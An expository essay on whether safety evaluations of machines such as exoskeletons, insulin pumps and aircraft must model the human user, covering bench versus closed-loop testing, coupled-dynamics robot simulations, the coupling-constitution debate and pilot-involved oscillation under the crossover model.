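# Whether safety evaluations of learning and control systems must model the human user as part of the system

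## What does it mean to count the user as part of the system?

A safety evaluation is a test, simulation or proof that engineers use to decide whether a machine will harm anyone. Many of the machines evaluated this way, such as driver-assistance systems, robot arms, insulin pumps and motorised leg braces, work in constant contact with a user, meaning a person who operates, wears, supervises or rides in the machine. The user reacts to the machine, and the machine's sensors pick up the reaction. Evaluations still often run without a user, or with a dummy or a recorded or random signal in the user's place. This is reasonable, because people take time to recruit, differ from one another and can get hurt. The question is when results obtained without a user still hold with one.

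### An exoskeleton on the bench and on the body

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable motorised frame that applies torque at the wearer's joints. In *A Lightweight Powered Hip Exoskeleton With Parallel Actuation*, Archangeli, Ortolano and colleagues (2025) describe one that weighs 5.3 kg and assists the hip forwards and backwards and from side to side. For the bench tests, they anchored one end of the joint to a fixed force sensor and the other to the ground, then commanded sudden torque steps of 5 or 15 newton-metres. The torque rose within 9 to 17 milliseconds, overshot by 7 to 39 percent, and settled to within about 1 newton-metre of the command.

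Control engineers call the physical thing being controlled the plant. On the bench, the plant is the frame and its actuators, but once a person wears the device it also includes the leg inside the brace, which moves with the frame. The controller turns measurements into commands to the plant. In this device, a program uses the hip's motion to estimate how far through a stride the wearer is, looks up the torque planned for that moment and sends the matching current to the motors. The state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what a system does next. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) give the example of a weight on a spring, whose state is its position and velocity.

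When a person walks in the exoskeleton, it runs in a closed loop, meaning its output affects its later inputs. The torque moves the leg, the leg's motion updates the estimate of the stride, and the estimate sets the timing of the next torque. Bolting the joint down breaks that loop, so the bench test is an open-loop test, in which the inputs are recorded or scripted and do not respond to what the machine does. Such tests are routine. *A Pediatric Knee Exoskeleton With Real-Time Adaptive Control for Overground Walking* also describes fixing the device to an aluminium frame to measure its response time and bandwidth.

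Archangeli and colleagues warn that their test frame was much stiffer than a human body, which affects how the torque responds at different frequencies. The device has no force sensor, so it cannot correct a torque that comes out wrong on a softer support. From the bench tests, they concluded only that the device was fit to try on people, because the large delays and amplification appeared near 20 cycles per second and almost all human movement is below 5.

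Five healthy young adults then walked on a treadmill with it for 60 seconds in each condition. Sideways torque during the leg's swing had the expected effect. Pushing the leg outwards widened steps to 1.24 times their unassisted width, and pulling it inwards narrowed them to 0.86 times. Torque applied while the foot was on the ground did not follow the same pattern. Outward torque widened steps to 1.14 times their unassisted width, but inward torque gave 1.05, which is within one standard error of no change. A bench test could not have measured these effects because the frame is bolted in place and nobody is walking in it.

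A disturbance is an input that engineers treat as external to the system and describe only by a bound or a probability distribution, such as a gust of wind or sensor noise. The safe set contains the states in which no harm occurs. For a walker, it might hold every posture from which the person can still recover balance. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is "forward invariant", meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same definition to the closed loop, which is the plant with its controller running. This matters for users because invariance is a property of particular dynamics, and anyone who changes the dynamics has to establish it again.

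Where a system ends is a matter of convention. The lecture notes *control systems lec1* (University of Technology, Iraq, 2024) define a control system so that the person who flips a light switch is outside it, and leaving the person out does no harm in that case. Åström and Murray say that the choice of model depends on the questions one wants to answer.

### Three ways to represent a user

The simplest way to represent the user is with a fixed script. The engineer chooses the user's contribution in advance as a function of time, u_h(t), and applies it to the machine. Testing the machine empty is the limiting case, where u_h is always zero. Archangeli and colleagues used a script when they moved the exoskeleton's frame by hand in a regular swing, to imitate walking and measure how much the device resisted. *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) describes another, in which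 the exoskeleton walked with a mannequin inside before patients used it. A script gives the same test every time and can include weight, range of movement, wear over many cycles and any awkward sequence that someone thought to write down, but it cannot represent how a user responds to the machine. The mannequin was a fair stand-in for people with complete paralysis of the legs, but the trial also admitted patients with low-to-moderate spasticity, whose involuntary muscle contractions a mannequin cannot reproduce.

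The second representation is an added input. The usual model of a machine with state x and controller π is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with u = π(x) + u_h.

Here f describes how the plant moves without input, g describes the effect of an input, and u_h is whatever the user adds to the controller's command. The engineer knows u_h only by a bound, such as a maximum force, or by a probability distribution. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reports that work on autonomy with a human in the loop typically brings the person into the dynamics in a way like this, for instance as an "un-modeled disturbance". *Sitting, Standing and Walking Control of the Series-Parallel Hybrid Recupera-Reha Exoskeleton* (2024) treats the wearer similarly. The device walked empty and then with a person inside, and the paper describes the wearer as added weight and an external force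 for which the motors compensated.

An added input can represent how hard or how often users push, including pushes nobody planned for. A bound on the input covers every signal within it, including those from a user who responds to the machine, provided the responses stay within the bound. Modeling the input with a distribution, by contrast, usually requires assuming that u_h is independent of x. Neither approach can represent a user who changes f or g, for example by stiffening a leg.

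A simulated case from diabetes care shows how a safety evaluation can fail when it assumes that the user's actions are independent of the system's state. *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) examines automated insulin delivery, in which a controller reads a glucose sensor and drives a pump. The standard safety certificate assumes an "average user" whose meals and extra doses arrive as random noise. Under that assumption the controller was safe, and would bring glucose back to its target of 120 mg/dL about three hours after a 100-gram carbohydrate meal. But the simulated user checked after two hours, saw a reading above 300, and followed clinical guidance by taking a correction dose of (300 − 120)/20 = 9 units of insulin. Combined with the insulin the controller had already delivered, this dose pushed glucose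 below 70, the threshold for hypoglycaemia. The user then ate 15 grams of carbohydrate, which raised glucose above 180 and gave the user a reason to take another correction dose. Each of these actions was a response to the glucose level, so they could not be modelled as independent noise.

The third representation makes the user a second system, with a state x_h of its own:

dx/dt = F(x, x_h)
dx_h/dt = f_h(x_h, x).

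The user's state might include posture, muscle activation, fatigue and what the user expects the machine to do next. The equations for the user and the machine each contain the other's state. Åström and Murray call this feedback, where two dynamical systems influence each other. They add that cause-and-effect reasoning about such a pair is circular, so one has to analyse the pair as a whole. Together, the user and machine form the coupled system, and f_h is a user model, a mathematical or computational description of how the user's actions depend on what the machine does.

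Modelling the user as a second system can capture delay, memory and learning, as well as oscillations that neither the user nor the controller would produce alone. But nobody knows the user's dynamics, f_h, exactly, so the safety verdict may hold only for the modelled users. Banerjee and colleagues built a small model of this kind from the records of 20 patients over 22 weeks, with a chain of probabilities for the size of the next meal and a set of learned rules for the dose. Five simulated patients spent 3 percent of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL under a controller trained against this model, compared with 6.8 percent under a conventional predictive controller. This is encouraging, but the comparison included no real patients.

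A detailed body model is not enough to make the user a responsive part of the system. A simulation can include hundreds of muscles and still have the user walk exactly the same way whatever the machine does. *A Comprehensive Dynamic Simulation Framework for Coupled Neuromusculoskeletal-Exoskeletal Systems* (2023) joins a model of muscles and skeleton to an exoskeleton, and criticises earlier methods for often taking the human motion as given and neglecting how muscles contract.

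### How fast users change, and which users

Users respond on several timescales. They react within fractions of a second, as when a wearer catches a stumble, and learn over minutes to weeks. Their habits change over months. For example, a driver who has come to rely on an assistance system may use it on roads where he would once have driven himself. A reaction changes x_h but not f_h, whereas learning changes f_h. A change of habit can also change which situations the user and controller encounter. Learning and changes of habit are both adaptation, a lasting change in how a user or a controller responds, produced by experience of the other.

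These figures are a rough guide, because the user's speed matters only relative to the plant's. Glucose changes slowly, so the insulin user who responded after two hours was still quick enough to interfere with the controller.

The length of a test limits which of these changes it can reveal. In the hip exoskeleton study, the wearers already knew the device and had from a few minutes to half an hour to get used to the fit and settings. One minute of walking per condition is enough to observe reactions, but it reveals little about learning and nothing about habits. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) addresses co-adaptation, in which user and machine adapt at the same time, at the design stage. The controller was trained in simulation, and the experimenters then measured people's oxygen uptake as they walked with it.

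Users also differ in how they are connected to the machine. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish the human in the loop, who monitors and decides, from the human in the plant, whose body the machine acts on. A person with an insulin pump is both. An operator, such as someone steering a robot arm with a joystick, is in the loop but physically apart from the plant. Someone wearing the machine is always in the plant and usually in the loop as well, because the machine also measures each body movement. A supervising driver does little for long stretches and then has to take over, so attention is the user state that matters most. A passenger is mostly a load but can intervene in a few ways, such as by triggering an emergency stop.

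Pedestrians and other drivers also react to machines, and an engineer could write the same kinds of equation for them, but here they count as bystanders or other road users, not as users. Nobody has trained them on the machine, they have no controls, and each of them usually meets it only briefly, with little time to learn how it behaves. A companion to someone wearing a medical exoskeleton is one borderline case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) requires a training programme for the clinician, the user and a companion. A companion who watches over the wearer and knows the safety features is closer to a supervisor than to a passer-by.

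### When a user may be left out

To abstract the user away is to replace the user in an evaluation by nothing, a script, a distribution or a bound, while claiming that the safety verdict still holds for real users. Andrus and colleagues describe the danger as the "framing trap", the failure to model the full system of interest, and they also concede that technical work will always need some abstraction. A test is needed to tell the harmless omissions from the others. The one used throughout is this: a user may be left out if the safety verdict stays true for every user who could be put back. If A is the replacement and H is the set of people who could use the machine, then A is admissible when

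safe with A implies safe with h, for every h in H.

The test requires a machine judged safe with the replacement to be safe with every real user, but it does not require the reverse. A replacement harsher than any real user may condemn a machine that would have been safe, which disadvantages the manufacturer but still satisfies the test. Trying the machine on a few people does not automatically show that it is safe for every user. *Design and motion control of exoskeleton robot for paralyzed lower limb rehabilitation* describes the safety of its device as verified, but the wearing tests involved three healthy people, and the intended users have paralysed legs. When the verdict is a probability, an average over users is not enough either, because a low average can hide a high risk for one kind of user.

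Whether a replacement is admissible also depends on what the verdict is about, since the same device can pass the test of admissible abstraction for one hazard and fail it for another. The FDA order lists each risk of a powered exoskeleton beside the measures that address it. Battery testing and labelling address premature battery failure, while electrical and thermal tests, again with labelling, address burns and electric shock. None of these tests requires a wearer. For instability and falls, the list includes clinical testing and training along with the bench work, and for use error it consists of clinical testing, training and labelling.

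Engineers sometimes claim openly that a test need not account for differences between users. *The Passive Series Stiffness That Optimizes Torque Tracking for a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* justifies testing one person by conjecturing that the wearer changes the absolute size of the tracking errors but not the relation between stiffness and performance. This may well be right for choosing the better spring. But a safety limit on torque is an absolute value, and the conjecture implies that absolute values vary with the wearer.

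The claim that the user is part of the system has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that safety depends on the user as well as the machine. The insulin case makes this hard to deny, but a bound or a script might still account for the user well enough. The strong claim is that an evaluation is insufficient unless it includes the user's own dynamics, the f_h of the coupled equations. Thill and Riveiro (2019), in *Memento hominibus*, make the strong claim about neurally controlled machines, calling users "a non-abstractable part of the system itself". They argue that the user and such a machine are two dynamical systems that can perturb each other, and they would supplement ordinary verification with evaluation on that basis.

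Their argument concerns two kinds of controller, both of which they call neuromorphic, meaning modelled on nervous systems. The first is a deep network, an artificial neural network with many layers whose units pass on continuous numbers. The second is a spiking network, whose units accumulate input over time and send a brief pulse when it reaches a threshold.

The strong claim covers all machines, so a single evaluation that omits f_h and still passes the test of admissible abstraction refutes it in that form. The battery tests already do so for a hazard in which the user plays almost no part. Cases in which the user's reactions affect the machine are harder, and there the claim might still hold for some class of machines, such as the neurally controlled ones for which Thill and Riveiro made it.

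## Does the coupling argument show that the user cannot be left out?

Thill and Riveiro presented their argument about neurally controlled machines in a short paper for the University of Edinburgh's workshop *Robust Artificial Intelligence for Neurorobotics* (2019). The argument has five steps.

1. The usual metrics for learning machines treat people only as end users, who supply inputs and judge the result.
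2. A neurally controlled machine is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes over time according to definite rules, and so is a person.
3. Two dynamical systems that interact can change each other's behaviour in ways that a study of either one alone would miss.
4. It may therefore be possible to characterise such a machine adequately only while it interacts with its users.
5. Users are thus a non-abstractable part of the system, and an evaluation that treats them as passive is insufficient, for safety as for other purposes.

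The first step rests on a survey of current practice. Machine-learning researchers report accuracy, precision or squared error, while researchers in human-computer interaction report satisfaction, time on task and the number of mistakes. Developers of interactive learning systems usually combine the two lists, but this still does not measure the collaboration as a whole. The survey does not cover control engineering, where engineers had modelled the pilot as part of the control loop long before 2019, so the first step is true of only some traditions of evaluation.

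The paper qualifies the fourth step with "potentially" but drops the word from its conclusion that users are, "in effect", non-abstractable. The third step is only that coupling can change behaviour. The strong claim would also require showing that coupling does change behaviour in the machines at issue, and that no script, distribution or bound could capture the change.

Thill and Riveiro still think engineers should first check that a machine works as intended in principle, then evaluate it with users once it is ready for them. They propose no metric of their own and call for more research. Little such research appeared in the journal collection on the workshop's theme. The collection's editorial, *Robust Artificial Intelligence for Neurorobotics* (Hays, Ramamoorthy and Tetzlaff, 2021), summarises its ten articles, which cover subjects such as stereo vision, bat-like sonar and programming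 tools. None of the summaries describes a study of people using a machine.

The paper starts from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that regards thinking as something an agent does in continuous exchange with its surroundings. Computationalists, their rivals, look for mechanisms inside each individual and treat behaviour as the output of those mechanisms. Enactivists describe the agent and its environment, including other agents, as coupled dynamical systems. Many of them also hold that social interaction is part of social cognition, which is a contentious claim. Thill and Riveiro suggest that the approach may be useful even to those who reject the philosophy, and they take from it a demonstration with simulated robots.

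### Two robots with one neuron each

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, simulated two round robots on an endless empty plane. Each robot had two motors, two sound sensors and a source at its centre that emitted a constant sound. The sound faded with the square of the distance and faded further where it passed through the listening robot's body, so the two sensors usually received different intensities, which carried information about direction. An evolutionary algorithm copied the better controllers with small random changes over hundreds of generations, selecting for robots that approached each other quickly and stayed close. The researchers began with three neurons per robot, removed one, let the controllers evolve further, and then removed another. They were surprised to find that the robots could do the task with one neuron each.

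With a single neuron, their equation reduces to

τ ds/dt = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here s is the neuron's state, comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell, and τ sets how slowly it changes. The weight w is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, θ is a constant bias, and I is the input from the sound sensors. The neuron's output, σ(s + θ), drives one motor, and the other motor runs at a constant speed.

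If I is constant, this neuron cannot oscillate. The equation gives exactly one rate of change for each value of s. To oscillate, s would have to pass through the same value both rising and falling, which would require two different rates at that value. So s can only rise or only fall toward a fixed point, where the rate is zero.

With two neurons, the state is a point in a plane. It can travel round a loop, but it cannot be chaotic, which would mean staying within limits and never settling or repeating, while tiny differences in the starting state grow. The equations allow only one direction of travel at each point of the plane, so a path can never cross itself. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays within a bounded region must therefore approach a fixed point, a loop, or a circuit of paths that join fixed points. Chaos in a smooth system that runs without outside input needs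 at least three dimensions, where one stretch of a path can pass over another.

The usual measure of sensitivity to the starting state is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two states that begin a tiny distance d apart will be about d·e^(λt) apart after time t, as long as the gap remains small. The gap closes if λ is negative, and a positive λ in a deterministic system that stays within limits is the standard sign of chaos.

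Froese and colleagues let the evolved pair run for 3,000 units of time, ten times as long as a trial during evolution. The robots spiralled towards each other and collided, and their neurons began oscillating in a pattern that never quite repeated. The researchers estimated a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 and a dimension of 3 from the record of one neuron. The same neuron in isolation had an exponent of −0.414 and soon settled at a fixed point. If the exponents are per unit of the model's time, a small difference in state doubles about every 7.6 units in the coupled pair and halves about every 1.7 units in the isolated neuron. Noise is unlikely to explain the irregularity, because the simulation used no random numbers while it ran and a separate test for determinism gave 0.93 out of 1.

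This is good evidence for the third step of the argument. When coupled to another system, the neuron did something that it mathematically could not have done alone. It is unclear how common the effect is, since the researchers did not search the possible controllers systematically and do not expect every coupled pair of one-neuron systems to behave this way.

### Where the extra dimensions come from

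The isolated neuron lacked a partner, but it also lacked a moving body and anything to collide with. The state of the coupled pair has five variables. Two are the neurons, and the other three describe bodies in space, namely the distance between the robots and the direction of each as seen from the other. If one robot were replaced with a loudspeaker bolted to the ground, the system would still have three variables, which are the remaining robot's neuron and its distance and direction from the loudspeaker. Three variables are enough to permit chaos, though they do not guarantee it, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a responsive partner is needed.

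Collisions were essential in this model. When Froese and colleagues let the robots pass through each other and changed nothing else, the neurons behaved as before until the robots would first have collided, after about 175 units of time. Then the robots slid together until their centres coincided, and both neurons settled at a fixed point. Each robot still had a partner that responded to it, but those responses alone did not sustain the complex activity. Collisions also make the robots' velocities jump, so the coupled model is not smooth, and the theorem does not determine how many dimensions its chaos requires.

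The model does show that testing a controller with no surroundings can be misleading. An engineer could correct that mistake by adding a simulated body and some obstacles, without modelling any person. Froese and colleagues would probably agree, since they write that the same arguments hold for agents in complex environments in general. They also cite earlier work by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, who drove a two-neuron network with a regular wave and obtained chaos with an exponent of 0.023. The wave was a script in the terms used here, because it did not respond to the network.

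### Replacing the partner with a recording

A more relevant experiment for user modelling keeps the partner's signals and removes only their responses to the subject. *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) describes such an experiment, published by Murray and Trevarthen in 1985. They let two-month-olds and their mothers interact over live video, then switched to a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. The infants became distressed or withdrew.

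Froese and Di Paolo built a computer model of that situation. Two agents with three neurons each move left or right along a line. Each has a single sensor that is on only when the two overlap, with a 5 percent chance of a false reading at every time step. They score by crossing paths as far as possible from where they started, so they have to find each other, settle on a direction and travel together. The mean score was 268 over 150 runs with a live partner and 19 over another 150 runs with a recording of the partner's best performance.

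The live agent fails because the recording, unlike a live partner, does not move away a little at each contact. The contacts therefore lengthen until one of the agent's motor neurons reaches its maximum and stops responding to the sensor. The agent then falls behind and heads in the opposite direction. When both agents were live, the same pair had coped with a wide range of sensor and motor noise, so robustness to random noise did not predict how an agent would do with a partner that did not respond.

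A recording can sometimes replace a live partner, though. Iizuka and Ikegami, in *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour*, evolved simulated wheeled robots that take turns getting behind each other. Some pairs moved in regular loops and others moved chaotically. With an undisturbed recording of its partner, the live robot repeated its original run. The researchers then slightly disturbed the recorded path at step 340. In a chaotic pair, the difference grew until, around step 800, the live robot lost the pattern and could not recover it. In a regular pair, the live robot coped with the disturbance, as regular turn-takers often but not always did. How well a recording can replace a live partner therefore depends on the dynamics of the pair. A tester could learn something about this in advance by slightly disturbing the recording and checking whether the difference grows.

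Another model that Thill and Riveiro cite seemed to favour live interaction more generally. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) evolved pairs of agents with two neurons each to maximise their neural entropy, which measures how evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents in one of the best pairs reached 0.7568 and 0.8763. When one of them only replayed its earlier movements, the other's entropy fell to 0.4712. Entropy also fell in most of the other pairs.

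But these agents had evolved with live partners and were then tested with something they had never met. Their loss could come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained in and those it meets in use. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020) checked this in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* by evolving three-neuron agents with a recording from the start. These agents had significantly higher neural entropy than agents that evolved with live partners, although their movements were more regular. The researchers suggest that a rich environment can make up for a partner's missing responses in its effect on neural activity, but not on behaviour.

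A follow-up, *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021), had similarly mixed results. When agents interacted, the estimated dimension of a network's activity was, on average, higher than its number of neurons. But the solitary agents used for comparison received no input, and the researchers concede that richer input might explain the social agents' higher complexity.

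The direction of a substitute's error also matters for a safety evaluation. The recording that Froese and Di Paolo used made a successful pair fail. A tester who relied on it would have rejected a working machine, which the test of admissible abstraction permits. Supporting the strong claim requires the opposite error, where a machine passes with the substitute and then harms someone who responds. The insulin user who took correction doses is such a case when the substitute is random noise. None of these robot models provides one, because nobody scored them for harm. They also contain no people, and Froese and Di Paolo call theirs "purely conceptual".

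### Chaos is not the same as danger

Complex behaviour can be safe, so inferring danger from complexity requires a further argument. Safety requires only that the system stay inside its safe set, and a chaotic path can stay there forever without repeating itself. In Iizuka and Ikegami's turn-taking model, chaotic and regular pairs both performed well at their task, and the chaotic pairs adapted better to unfamiliar partners. The model leaves out collisions, so the chaos did not depend on them.

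A system that settles down, on the other hand, may settle into a harmful state. The two one-neuron robots came to rest at a fixed point exactly on top of each other. If one had been a solid machine and the other a person, that resting state would have been an accident. A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly small differences grow, so it doesn't show whether the state a system settles into is safe.

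Chaos does make evaluation harder, because small differences grow. One test run is a poor guide to the details of the next, and a replay of recorded inputs soon stops matching what would have happened. An evaluator would have to prove a limit that holds for every path or collect statistics over many runs. Both are possible without a complete model of the user, provided that whatever stands in for the user covers what users do.

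### Ordinary controllers couple to people too

Thill and Riveiro contrast neurally controlled machines with those built on classical computation. They argue that the disturbances a human can introduce in classical machines "essentially reduce to known states", so traditional ways of evaluating a system with users are good enough. They add that this also makes classical machines brittle in situations their designers did not foresee.

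The contrast is hard to maintain once a machine acts on a body. A program may have a short list of internal modes, but the loop also passes through the plant and the user, whose states vary continuously. The hip exoskeleton looks up its torques in a stored plan, and the wearer's movement still determines when the next torque arrives. Pilots and aircraft can fall into oscillations together under entirely conventional control laws. Even two very simple systems can do together what neither can do alone:

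dx/dt = −x − 2y
dy/dt = 2x − y.

Let x be an error in the machine's position and y the user's response to it. Without the terms that link them, each shrinks steadily to zero and cannot oscillate, for the same reason the isolated neuron cannot. With those terms, one solution is x = e^(−t) cos 2t and y = e^(−t) sin 2t, so both oscillate as they decay. The equations contain no neuron, and they are linear, meaning each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables.

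Froese and colleagues make a related point in a footnote. A controller that has no internal state and only maps present inputs to outputs does not produce purely reactive behaviour once it has a body, because its actions affect what it senses next. Many deep networks also retain nothing from one input to the next, so they do the same job in the loop as a formula π(x). The neuron in the robot model, like a spiking network, has a state that persists over time. Whether this makes the users of spiking networks harder to leave out needs separate evidence.

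The coupling argument therefore applies as much to a machine with a look-up table as to one with a deep network. Large networks are much harder to predict, though. Engineers can often list the modes of a rule-based program and check them one by one, but they cannot as easily predict how a large network will respond to the unusual inputs that users produce. This is a good reason to test networks on a wider range of user behaviour, but it does not show that the test must include the user's own dynamics.

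### Coupled to the system or part of it

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar inference. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a cognitive process can extend beyond the brain into the body and the environment. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected, as Froese and colleagues report, that a thing can be coupled to a cognitive system without being a constituent of it. They called the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. A lamp can make a person's pupils narrow without being part of the eye. The same objection applies when Thill and Riveiro conclude, from the fact that users and machines affect each other, that users are part of the system.

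Froese and colleagues built the one-neuron robots to answer this objection. They quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who holds that an agent and an environment with nonlinear coupling form a single system that cannot be broken down into separate parts, so the inference is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear. They add a criterion for membership. A process belongs to a system if it enables at least one other process in the system and at least one other process enables it. Beer's regular wave fails this criterion because it influenced the network but the network did not influence it. Each robot passes because its partner's movements depend on its own. Froese and colleagues also point out that the coupled neuron's activity had properties that the isolated neuron could not have produced, and conclude that the interaction partly constitutes that activity.

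A critic could accept all the measurements and still say that the partner only causes the neuron's complex activity. Chemero's dividing line is also doubtful as a guide for engineers, because in the linear example above each variable already changes what the other does. The membership criterion is more helpful because it distinguishes a responsive user, who is a second system, from a script, which is an added input that ignores the machine's state. But it would also count many other things as part of the system, such as a door that swings back when a robot pushes it.

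A safety evaluation does not need to settle the philosophical question of whether the user is part of the system or an outside cause. If a change in how the user responds would change whether the machine leaves its safe set, the evaluator has to take those responses into account either way. The equations are the same in both cases, and the weak claim requires only that the machine's safety depend causally on the user's responses.

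Even if the philosophical argument succeeded, it would not establish the strong claim. Engineers regularly replace undisputed parts of a machine with a bound. Friction in a robot's gearbox is clearly part of the robot, yet a proof that the robot is safe for every amount of friction up to some maximum also holds for the real gearbox, if its friction stays below that maximum. A user could likewise be fully part of the system and still be replaceable with a bound. Showing that a user cannot be replaced this way would require a machine that is safe with its real users but fails under any bound wide enough to cover them. Only a model of how those users respond could show that such a machine is safe.

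## Can a stable machine and a competent user be unstable together?

Yes, and the clearest evidence comes from aircraft. A pilot trying to hold a steady aircraft exactly on course can set it swinging, with each correction making the next swing larger. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) traces such oscillations back to the time of the Wright brothers. Accident reports often blamed the pilot, because an aircraft left to its flight control system ordinarily stays stable. The Council concluded that most of the severe cases came from design faults that misled the pilot, and it replaced the usual name, "pilot-induced oscillation", with "pilot-involved oscillation".

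A 1960 flight recording from a T-38 trainer shows how much the pilot's involvement can matter. The automatic stabilising system started a small, fast pitching motion while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. When he switched the system off and tried to steady the aircraft himself, a new oscillation began at 1.2 cycles per second. Within about a cycle it reached five times the force of gravity in each direction, then grew to eight times, close to the aircraft's design limits. It ended when he stopped trying to control the motion.

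### How operators adjust to a machine

Before the Second World War, some researchers doubted that mathematics could describe an aircraft with a pilot at the controls. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), McRuer and Krendel quote W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who argued that pilots change their methods to suit each machine, so a law of control found with one aircraft would not hold for the next. McRuer's crossover model describes a regular pattern in those changes.

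In the basic experiment, an operator watches a display that shows only the error, the gap between a simulated machine's output and a target. The target moves unpredictably, and the operator moves a control to keep the error near zero. Experimenters then change the machine and record what the operator does differently. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) summarise the results for three kinds of machine. If the control sets the machine's speed, the operator responds roughly in proportion to the error. If it sets position, the operator smooths the response over time. If it sets acceleration, the operator anticipates by also responding to how fast the error is changing. In every case, the operator responds after a short delay.

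These adjustments largely cancel the differences between the plants, so the operator and plant together behave in much the same way each time. For frequencies near a value ω_c, the model is

Y_H(s) Y_P(s) ≈ ω_c e^(−Ts)/s.

Y_H is the operator's response, Y_P is the plant's, and s is the variable that control engineers use for frequency. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, puts the right-hand side into words as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. An integration adds up its input over time, as a tank adds up the water that flows into it. Written as an equation in time, the model is

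dm/dt = ω_c ε(t − T),

where m is the machine's output and ε is the error. The output moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the error T seconds earlier. With ω_c at 3 radians per second, an error of 1 degree produces a correction of 3 degrees per second. A cycle has 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is about one cycle every two seconds. The delay T covers the whole loop, including the operator's eyes, nerves and muscles and any slowness in the machine.

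Jagacinski and Flach suggest that, if the model is right, researchers are more likely to find constant patterns in people and their environment together than in people alone. The function f_h in the coupled equations depends partly on the machine, so a user model based on responses to one machine may be wrong for another.

The model describes the settled behaviour of practised operators who give their full attention to one task while the plant stays the same, so it does not cover learning or sudden changes. McRuer and Krendel also emphasise that adapting requires the operator to concentrate harder, puts them under more stress and leaves them less capacity for anything unexpected.

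### What a quarter of a second can do

Gain is the size of a response relative to the size of the error that prompted it. In the crossover model, the gain for an error that oscillates at frequency ω is ω_c/ω, so the loop responds strongly to slow errors and weakly to fast ones. The gain crosses 1 at ω_c, which gives the model its name.

Corrections also arrive late. Engineers measure this lateness as part of a cycle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The integration makes every correction 90 degrees late, and the delay adds another 57.3 × ωT degrees. A correction that arrives 180 degrees late comes when the error has already changed sign, so it enlarges the error. If the gain at that frequency is 1 or more, the swing does not die away. The phase margin is how much more lateness the loop could tolerate at ω_c:

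phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c T.

The loop is stable while this margin is positive, which means ω_c must stay below π/(2T).

If the total delay is 0.3 seconds, the loop is stable for any ω_c below 5.2 radians per second. An operator working at 3 radians per second has a phase margin of about 38 degrees and a gain margin of about 1.7, meaning the operator could respond about 1.7 times as strongly before reaching the stability limit. These figures are realistic for aircraft. According to the National Research Council, pilots in demanding tracking tasks typically work with a gain margin of only about 1.5.

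If the machine adds 0.25 seconds of delay, perhaps from a slower computer or a filter on a sensor, the total becomes 0.55 seconds and the limit falls to 2.9 radians per second. With the same operator still working at 3, the combined system is now unstable. An error would swing back and forth about every 2.2 seconds and double in size about every 11 seconds. The operator is as skilled as before, and the machine alone is no less stable. If its control sets its speed, for example, it still stops soon after the operator centres the control.

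The operator can keep the loop stable by responding more gently. At 1.5 radians per second the phase margin is about 43 degrees, slightly more than it was before the extra delay. Errors now take longer to correct, but that may not matter on a calm day, so testers would report that the machine is controllable and miss the fault. If a gust near the ground or a narrow target then pushes the operator back to 3 radians per second, the loop becomes unstable.

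A delay matters more when the operator works faster. The extra quarter-second uses up 7 degrees of phase margin at 0.5 radians per second but 43 degrees at 3. This fits Lu's finding, in *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic Approach*, that operators' performance and behaviour are most sensitive to changes in the plant around the crossover frequency.

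An open-loop test would not show the instability. If engineers replayed a recorded stick movement, the machine would make the right movement a quarter of a second late, and no oscillation would grow. They could still predict the instability without a pilot by measuring the machine's delay on the bench and putting it into the formula, but they would need to know how strongly and how late users respond. Upper limits on ω_c and on the user's delay would be enough, if they held for users of this particular machine under pressure. These limits constrain how the user responds to the machine, as does passivity, a condition on the energy that the two exchange. A limit on the size of the user's input could not replace them, because the instability comes from the timing and strength of the response.

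### Control surfaces that fall behind

Engineers can measure a fixed delay on the ground. Rate limiting is harder to find because it adds delay only when the pilot asks for a large, fast movement. Most of the severe oscillations for which the National Research Council had flight recordings involved rate limiting.

Each control surface, such as the tailplane, is moved by an actuator with a top speed. For small commands, the surface follows the pilot with hardly any lag. If the pilot demands faster movement than the actuator can deliver, the surface falls behind, and it may still be moving one way after the pilot has reversed the stick. When the speed demanded by a smooth back-and-forth command peaks at twice the actuator's top speed, the surface reverses about 38 degrees of phase after the command does, a lag as large as the operator's entire phase margin in the first part of the example.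 The surface also moves less than the pilot commanded. That alone would lower the gain and steady the loop, but a pilot who does not know about the limit may respond by demanding more.

In some older aircraft, the controls resisted further movement when an actuator reached its limit. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals connect the cockpit to the control surfaces, the pilot may feel nothing when this happens. A slightly larger demand from the pilot can then suddenly add a long delay to the response of an aircraft that was handling well. Test pilots call this change a cliff.

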